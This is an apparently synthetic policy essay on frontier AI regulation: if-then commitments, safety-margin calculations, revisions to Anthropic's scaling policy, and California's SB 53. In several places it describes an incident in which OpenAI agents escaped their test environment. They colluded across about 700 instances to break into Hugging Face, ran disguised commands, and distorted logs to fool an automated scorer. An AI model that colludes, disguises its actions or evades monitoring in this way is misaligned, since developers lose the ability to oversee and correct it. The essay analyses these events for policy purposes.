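A release gate delays each launch, but the company can keep developing its next model in the meantime, so the delay need not build up from one model to the next. Having to wait before using a model to improve its successor could set a company back more, because the wait slows development itself and recurs with every generation. Amodei's plan moves the gate earlier to cover internal use, so it also makes the gate a greater disadvantage in a race.

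*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil (by training their own models on the outputs) and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but an American slowdown doesn't help against discoveries those companies make themselves. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips and coordination with China, and still regards a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

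Another objection is that the leading companies would benefit from the rules they are asking for. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related concern about the September essay. He wanted regulation but did not trust the industry to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

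Two parts of the November plan are the opposite of what an incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he writes that "complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Still, a rule that slows every company equally helps whichever one is ahead. The plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, which spares small firms, but a challenger would face the full requirements just as it was about to catch up. Public testers, funded by a levy that did not depend on their findings, could reduce the leaders' influence over the tests and spare a challenger the expense of arranging its own.

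## If-then commitments and the margin they need

In an if-then commitment, a company or regulator decides in advance which capability will trigger the commitment and which safeguards it will require. The commitment restricts only models that reach that capability, but it can apply at any stage, including training and internal use. A release gate delays every frontier model, but only when a company wants to release it.

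*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the idea in detail. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. The paper discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

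### An adviser on weapons

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them would want to use one. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a beginner as well as an expert could, which would greatly increase the number of people able to try.

The commitment starts with a tripwire, the capability that triggers it. Here the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person step-by-step advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%, and imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. Without such details, two testers could disagree about the same model because one had a trained chemist in mind and the other did not.

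Once a model has this ability, the company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The company also needs tests of whether a model is near the tripwire. The most informative experiment would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they succeeded, but successful participants would have made a weapon. Researchers can instead replace the pathogen with a harmless substitute that is similarly difficult to handle. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat to learn which steps beginners need the most help with. The simplest option is to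 ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to guide anybody through the practical work.

Finally, somebody has to check that the company ran the tests properly and that the safeguards work. Karnofsky expected companies to begin with their own boards and outside auditors. Governments could then turn commitments that had proved practical into law, perhaps as early as 2026. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

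### What a company settles beforehand

An if-then commitment fixes the safeguards in advance, so nobody has to negotiate them after a warning, when a launch may be days away and stopping would be expensive. OpenAI's on-call staff had no rule of this kind when they let the hacking evaluation run on 27 June 2026.

Conditional rules can also win support from people who disagree about how soon the danger will come. People who think it is near get safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little beyond the tests. A company that knows in advance which safeguards it will need can also hire people and start work early.

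An if-then commitment does not cover a danger that nobody listed. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not include an assessment of loss of control, the danger that materialised in the Hugging Face intrusion. Some safeguards help even against unlisted dangers, such as secure storage of the weights, which protects against theft whatever the thief wants the model for. Karnofsky also considers if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, which people may have to notice and respond to as they happen.

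Even for a listed danger, the commitment settles only what the company must do if a model reaches the tripwire. People can still argue about whether it has, and most disputes since 2023 have been about that.

### How large the margin must be

Safeguards take time to build, so the warning has to come before a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards due when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. The right size for the buffer depends on three delays and on how fast the capability grows.

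Suppose a company tests its models every T months, takes e months to run a test and interpret it, and needs m months to put the safeguards in place. In the worst case, the model crosses the tripwire just after a test. The next test starts T months later, the result arrives e months after that, and the safeguards are ready after another m months. Over that whole period, a capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of

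2^((T + e + m)/d).

The tripwire must be at least this far below the dangerous level. The factor is the safety margin.

Suppose the doubling time is four months, the test takes one month and the safeguards take six. Six months is realistic. Anthropic published plans for stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in October 2024 and activated the safeguards in May 2025. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) that would match the participants in its bug bounty programme. It finished in October, after seven and a half months, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

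| Testing interval | Margin if development continues | Margin if development pauses at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Quarterly | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Half-yearly | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Yearly | 27 | 9.5 |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can carry out attacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. A company that tests quarterly must set the tripwire at about 7 hours, and one that tests yearly at about 1.5 hours. A tripwire that low would catch many models that are far from dangerous, and their developers would have to pay for safeguards up to a year too early.

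Pausing at the alarm removes m from the formula, because the model stops improving while the company builds the safeguards. With these figures, that divides every margin by 2.8. The pause has to cover everything that makes the model more capable, including training, better tools and larger token budgets. It also delays development by six months. Companies have a good reason to start work on the safeguards early, because having them ready before the alarm gives the same smaller margin without a pause.

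If the doubling time falls from four months to three, the quarterly margin without a pause rises from 5.7 to about 10. The margin also needs to allow for measurement error. For example, the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler found possible in METR's time horizons would raise a margin of 5.7 to 13.

A true jump in capability can exceed any margin, because the formula assumes steady growth. Suppose the margin is 5.7 and a model is just below the tripwire at one checkpoint. If the next checkpoint is eight times as capable, it will be past the dangerous level before anyone can test it. The company could multiply its margin by the largest jump it expects, but nobody knows how large a jump could be. GPT-6 Astra has already far exceeded a forecast.

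Only safeguards that are already running can protect against a jump like that. A company could treat every new checkpoint as dangerous until it passes testing, by monitoring it, storing it securely and giving very few staff access. This would slow research, but no one would need to forecast the jump.

### Whether a warning comes first

The margin also depends on a less dangerous ability, which researchers call a precursor, appearing before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

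Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out how much the companies' safety plans rely on this. Evaluators choose precursors, design tasks that should reveal them, and stop development if a model succeeds before precautions are ready. The plans work only if the model cannot acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, and if the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. The gap must be at least as large as the safety margin defined above.

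Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can yet rigorously justify either assumption. The two abilities may arise together if both come from the same improvement. For instance, a model that gets better at noticing its own mistakes might improve at easy and hard hacking tasks at the same time. Howe found an early precursor in very small models, but only by knowing in advance what to look for.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They propose that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. They think several of the assumptions cannot be justified now, so this rule could stop most frontier development. Supporters of a pause may welcome that, but a government that wants development to continue would not adopt the rule as written. It could still require companies to publish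 their testing interval, their estimate of d and the margin they use, so that outsiders could check whether the numbers are consistent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

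| Version | Promise to pause | Longest time between tests | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If safeguards are not ready | 3 months | Sixfold |
| October 2024 | If safeguards are not ready | 6 months | No fixed number |
| Since February 2026 | Only in certain competitive situations | Reports every 3 to 6 months | No fixed number |

The 2023 policy measured its sixfold margin in effective compute and required a test each time effective compute grew fourfold, so in the worst case only a factor of 1.5 remained for running the test and preparing the safeguards. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate in the current policy, that factor lasts about two months. Most safeguards take longer than that to build from scratch, so the margin depended on either early preparation or the promise to pause.

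In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, skipped some basic elicitation methods, and, in one domain, not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It then lengthened the time limit from three months to six, saying the shorter limit had pushed staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It also replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how further development would affect capabilities, because the science could not support a precise number.

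Both reasons are plausible. But with the figures used above, lengthening the interval from three months to six raises the necessary margin from 5.7 to 9.5. Anthropic therefore dropped its numerical margin in the same update that made a larger one necessary. It kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute requires a test, which limited the effect of this change during large training runs.

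The commitment had its clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third safety level for the first time. The company was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but it added the safeguards anyway, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards and says the cost was reasonable. Earlier that month, however, the company had narrowed the level's security standard so it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking the model, and that an employee who stole the weights would not much affect that danger.

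In February 2026, Version 3 ended the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their safeguards. Anthropic says it may also pause in other situations, but it does not have to.

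Anthropic said it made the change because it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a report by the think tank RAND had described security strong enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

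The argument about competition is reasonable for one company, but every other company can make it too, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it says in the policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers. Until that happens, the promise to delay is weakest when several companies are closely matched, as they are now.

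Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In its defence, Anthropic changed the policy openly and before reaching the higher thresholds. Still, the record suggests that a company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise if doing so is not too burdensome. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could add without undue burden and withdrew the promise that might have stopped it from competing.

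### A threshold of two and a figure of 1.97

The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a tripwire. A company crosses this one if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic has changed the wording of the threshold several times. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. According to the policy, the threshold "has proven difficult to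 operationalize".

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

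On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the model itself did not seem to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

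Counting expected progress is sensible because much of the evidence arrives late. Anthropic warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. If METR's suspicion about July is correct, the company took almost four months to recognise that it had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders cannot check them.

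The policy does not require a pause when this threshold is crossed. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to look for threats in the logs. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically. It must publish its findings and have an outsider review them. Its jailbreak work, finished in October, was part of the same plan, so this safeguard was ready about a month before the alarm. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead probably does not apply, because its leading competitors are rarely more than a few months behind.

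The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, criticised Anthropic that month for what its statement called a "reckless" race towards AI that can build itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, joined the criticism. The complaint has some force, because a reader of the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy might have expected the company to stop if it reached such a threshold without adequate safeguards, whereas the current version lets it continue while it builds them.

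At the end of the month, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases, which Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy did not require this pause, so Anthropic can reverse it whenever it chooses. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment too, but it has no test for when the condition has been met.

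### Internal models

The if-then commitments of 2023 already covered training, but Anthropic has since become more specific about internal use. In 2024 it required access controls and monitoring for staff use of models under its third safety level. Its current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. The requirement covers risks from automated research and from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

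The public could therefore hear about a dangerous internal model sooner than California officials would from a quarterly summary. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Staff may be using the model in the meantime. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, which could catch a problem earlier. The report also lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its analysis.

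### Mythos 5.2 and biology

Anthropic's biology tests are the closest real counterpart to the weapons adviser in Karnofsky's example. A model reaches the lower of the company's two thresholds, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are needed to develop a new weapon.

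Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the CB-1 threshold and below the CB-2 threshold, "with some uncertainty". In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

That doubt is justified, because the tests trade speed against realism. Anthropic wrote in February that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. If a trial takes six months instead of one, the margin for quarterly testing rises from 5.7 to 13.5. Skill in biology may double more slowly than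 every four months, which would reduce the margin, but nobody has measured its doubling time reliably.

Anthropic's response at the lower threshold is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The safeguards therefore don't depend on whether the model is slightly above or below CB-2, which gives some protection if the tests are wrong. They would not be enough if a jump in capability made the model useful to well-funded experts who could get around them.

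### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

As Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from late 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI could develop the model further only if the risk was high or lower, so it had to stop development if the risk was rated critical.

The April 2025 version dropped the two lowest levels. It required safeguards before release for models with high capability, and also during development for models with critical capability. It allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and kept its safeguards stronger. OpenAI's reasoning resembled the argument about competitors that Anthropic made ten months later. Karnofsky had suggested such an escape clause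 to keep irresponsible companies from gaining an advantage.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating its cyber risk critical, the highest level. Under the 2023 draft, it could have released the model only if safeguards had lowered the risk to medium. The ratings are not exactly comparable, because the draft rated a model's risk after safeguards and the later version rates what the model can do. Still, a critical rating could previously lead to a halt, whereas it now mainly determines which safeguards the company must add.

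OpenAI's 2026 rewrite, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers more dangers, including loss of control, but heavily qualifies its commitments on risk tiers and internal models. The monitoring rule OpenAI adopted after the July intrusion is a better if-then commitment for internal use, because it applies to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined critical capability levels but did not specify which safeguards each one required. Karnofsky notes that the company would decide case by case. If safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The framework therefore defined the "if" but left most of the "then" undecided, so the company would still have had to debate the safeguards after an alarm. The February 2025 version recommended a level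 of security for each capability. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could dangerously accelerate AI research.

### How SB 53 enforces a company's own promise

SB 53 makes these promises partly enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises a hacking test and the company skips it, California's attorney general can sue, even though no law requires that test. But the state cannot penalize a company for skipping a test its framework never promised, so the law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

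A company can also change its promises, and SB 53 does not require advance notice. If a new model is about to reach a tripwire, the company could raise the tripwire first and explain the change up to 30 days later. Anthropic sets itself a stricter deadline, promising to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no later than the day it takes effect.

But Anthropic meets its legal duties under SB 53 through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the promise to delay would not violate the act unless that framework contained it too. OpenAI also has two documents, and its dispute with the Midas Project was partly about which one it had to follow. A voluntary policy can still create some liability, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless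 the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

The penalty is also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, the minimum for a large developer. The company could easily lose more than that by delaying an important model for a month. The publicity of a lawsuit might deter it more than the fine.

Legislators could make the promises harder to abandon without setting the thresholds. For example, they could require a company to publish any weakening of its framework three months before the change takes effect. If the company tested quarterly and had to share the results, officials and outside researchers would usually have a new set before the old safeguards lapsed.

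## The argument that reports are enough

Defenders of light-touch rules think that officials will usually get enough warning to write a good rule later, and that a rule written now would probably be a bad one. Few of them believe that a quarterly summary can stop a dangerous model. Their argument has four premises: small harms come before large ones, nobody yet knows enough to write good thresholds, mistaken rules do more harm than late ones, and people adapt quickly once they know of a danger.

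The best-known defenders of this argument take AI seriously. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, call it a "normal technology", meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet. The podcast host Wiblin says that Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. But Ball opposes most attempts to regulate its development.

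Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies in question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gave his starting date as 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He made the statements below before he joined.

### Small harms before large ones

Kapoor and Narayanan call the first premise their continuity hypothesis. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that the summer's events support it. The agents were still "far from causing serious harm" and bad at covering their tracks when the public learned what they were doing. Even these small harms provoked a fierce reaction.

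The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* fits this account. It places the incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4, with two more serious levels above them.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR and Redwood Research investigate the intrusion, fears it may be the last warning this clear. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. Such agents could then weaken the systems meant to find them.

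Both sides agree that the agents hid their actions badly. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a sign of limited ability, but Cotra points out that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Some of the agents' tricks did distort the logs that the investigators read, which gives some support to Cotra's reading. No one knows how much better the agents would have hidden their actions if they had been trying to fool people.

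The premise also depends on there being many small incidents that people can notice. Suppose n incidents come before a serious one, and people notice each with independent probability q. The chance of at least one warning is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 80 incidents and a 5% chance of noticing each, it is 98%. If agents learn to hide better and q falls to 0.5%, the chance drops to 33%. If only ten incidents come first, it is 40% even with q at 5%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an agent that finds a reliable hiding place can use it every time.

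Somebody must then understand the warning. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, published in the Oman Observer, a former counterterrorism official writes that the signs of danger are often visible but nobody puts them together in a way that prompts action. This fairly describes OpenAI between May and July, when different teams held different pieces of the evidence.

Even after the intrusion, commentators disagreed about what it meant. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner (2026) in *Fortune*). Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacked a viral retelling that described the agents as secret civilisations. But people can disagree about the agents' nature and still want better safeguards. The neuroscientist Anil Seth,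 whom Marcus quotes in support, also wrote that the incident showed a need for far better testing and containment.

Kapoor and Narayanan kept the continuity hypothesis but changed their minds on other points. They now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. These concessions matter greatly for timing, because a harm that begins during a test can come before any rule that applies only from release, and fast progress in one field shortens the period in which small harms can serve as a warning.

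### Evidence before thresholds

The second premise has the widest support. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He published the report in October, three months after the intrusion. Critics see the same speed of change as a reason to have safeguards ready.

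The Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues gives a fuller version of the argument. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Ball advised on the study and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write it. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, so both men now work for companies that the act covers.

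Ball had made a stricter version of the argument in 2024. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member, quotes him as calling a regulation-first approach "backwards" because it would punish developers before anyone had reasonable technical standards for a properly working model. He made an exception for narrow laws on carefully specified uses or features of AI.

The difficulty is that the evidence may arrive together with the harm. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued during the debate over SB 1047 that proof that AI can cause a catastrophe would itself be a catastrophe, so people should hope never to see it. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a similar warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly.

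Waiting for evidence also adds a further delay, because legislators need time to act once the evidence comes in. Transformer supposed that they might need 24 months after a model had crossed a tripwire. An ability that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in that time, so when the law came into force, it would apply to models very different from the one that prompted it.

Defenders can reply that evidence of danger need not involve any damage. AISI built a hardened network for OpenAI's models to attack and found that they could break into it. This is a good answer for hacking, but it works less well for biological weapons, because the ability to help make them is harder to test safely.

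In 2024, Transformer proposed a compromise in which legislators would require companies to write if-then commitments and keep them. The law would not set the thresholds, because researchers did not yet know which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. SB 53 takes a similar approach. Someone who opposes waiting to regulate can therefore accept that it is too early to fix thresholds in law and still support binding commitments.

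If the law is meant to gather evidence, however, the present laws are poorly designed for it. California's quarterly summaries need not contain any measurements, and the state decided that no report was required on the Hugging Face intrusion, the most informative event of the year. Anyone who thinks the law should gather evidence should want companies to report near misses and graded test results.

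People who argue that reports are enough should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise they can treat each finding as a reason to wait for the next one, and keep gathering evidence without ever acting on it.

### The price of an early rule

Ball worries mainly about rules that are hard to undo. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in their interview that we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world we were trying to avoid.

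The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) argues that companies that spend money on compliance have less to invest, and that expensive rules protect established firms by keeping newcomers out. The studies behind this argument cover regulation in general, so a legislator can't use them to estimate what a tripwire for frontier models would cost. The claim about newcomers also applies least to a law like SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

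In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a historical example. The US government once argued that encryption would help criminals. It restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

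The example shows that early rules can target the wrong thing and hold back something valuable, but also that a government can repeal a mistaken rule. Repeal doesn't bring back the benefits people missed in the meantime, and that loss is real, but a government has no similar way to reverse an epidemic.

How the two costs compare depends on the size of the worst case. Suppose a safeguard costs developers $200 million a year and halves the chance of a particular disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the safeguard is worth having only if the disaster's yearly probability is above 4%. If it would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.04%. These figures are only illustrative, but the effect of the worst case's size explains much of the disagreement. Someone who thinks the worst case is a pandemic will be less willing to wait for evidence than someone who thinks it is an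 expensive data breach, even if they agree about everything else.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that a fixed computing threshold will become outdated as methods change and will tempt developers to count their computing in ways that keep them below it. It compares this to bank customers who split up large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. The objection also applies to light-touch laws such as SB 53, which uses a computing threshold to decide who must report.

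Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, have a good answer, which is to apply frontier AI laws to large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would also help with timing, because a duty on the company can apply before a given model exists. It could cover a training run in its first week, or a research model that nobody plans to sell. Ball was therefore less hostile to regulation in 2025 than his 2024 argument suggests, though he still didn't want the law to specify what a safe model looks like.

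Kapoor and Narayanan also leave room for some precautions. Their May essay replied to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal. By their account, Thompson concluded that it was not, because its emergent abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justified extraordinary government action. They responded that an intervention is more extraordinary if it targets harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification must be.

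A ban on publishing open-weight models has at least two of these features. It guards against future misuse, and it burdens developers for what strangers might do. But suppose a legislature, through the normal process, requires companies to monitor their own agents during hacking tests. The company would be responsible for any break-in, and after July the harm would not be purely hypothetical. This is an ordinary safety rule by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria. They also wrote in September that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

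Some of the strongest objections to AI restrictions concern much more drastic measures. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption. Even if he is right, that has little bearing on whether a company should pause a test after its agents escape.

Other sceptics would regulate the use of AI and leave its development largely alone. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules for domestic uses broadly feasible but thinks structural constraints weaken the usual methods when governments apply them to frontier development. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. Regulating those industries makes sense when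 a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, but it would not have helped in July, when the agents were working for their own developer and no other industry had bought them.

There is also a political argument for modest rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a possible veto from a president whose administration prefers light regulation. That may be a good reason to pass a modest bill first, but it does not reduce the harm a late rule would do.

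### How quickly people respond to a warning

Ball defends slow government on principle. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should want something first and officials should then respond. On this view, reports are valuable because the public learns from them what to react to.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Software makers responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing them automatically, issuing better patches and paying people who reported flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government help might plausibly have reduced the damage.

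The months after the Hugging Face intrusion offer a partial test, because the danger became public on a known date. The table measures time from OpenAI's public statement on 21 July.

| What happened | Date | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 2 |
| AI companies sign a letter against banning open-weight models | 24 July | 3 |
| Companies announce an alliance to build open defensive tools | 27 July | 6 |
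| OpenAI publishes its technical account | 26 August | 36 |
| California sues OpenAI | 15 November | 117 |
| California recommends an emergency shutdown power | 18 November | 120 |
| Congress passes a frontier AI law | Not by early December | More than 130 |

*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, joined the alliance within a week. But many of them had signed the letter, which shows that a fast response to a warning may also be an attempt to prevent regulation.

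Congress could respond to the warning in two days because drafters had already started work on the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill's text reflected seven weeks of revision, so they had been at work since early June.

After a reporting law passes, officials still have to decide which incidents it covers. In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in June that, four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. The institute expects the phrase "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble in AI law.

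The executive branch can act faster. According to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), the Trump administration had promised to reduce AI oversight, but in June 2026 it created the first federal review framework for frontier models by executive order. That was a considerable reversal, but the framework was already in place when OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

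Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They write that resilience needs planning and investment, that the American government's record on it is underwhelming, and that policymakers who fail to improve may have to resort to the extraordinary measures they should have avoided. Their May essay lists many tasks for the government, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses, rather than claiming that society will adapt on its own once companies file reports.

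Supporters' best argument against relying on restrictions is that adversaries can match the leading models within months. But defenders have only the same few months. A government that starts working on resilience only after a warning will probably finish too late, so relying on reports also requires people to prepare before they have proof.

### Slow harms and fast ones

The four premises work well together for harms that build up gradually and can be reversed. In the AI-assisted attacks on old software weaknesses that British officials described in November, many small attacks came before any larger one, and each provided evidence about the attackers' tools. The remedy was ordinary security practice, which organisations could apply without a new law. Reports could help a great deal here, because other organisations can use one victim's experience to protect themselves.

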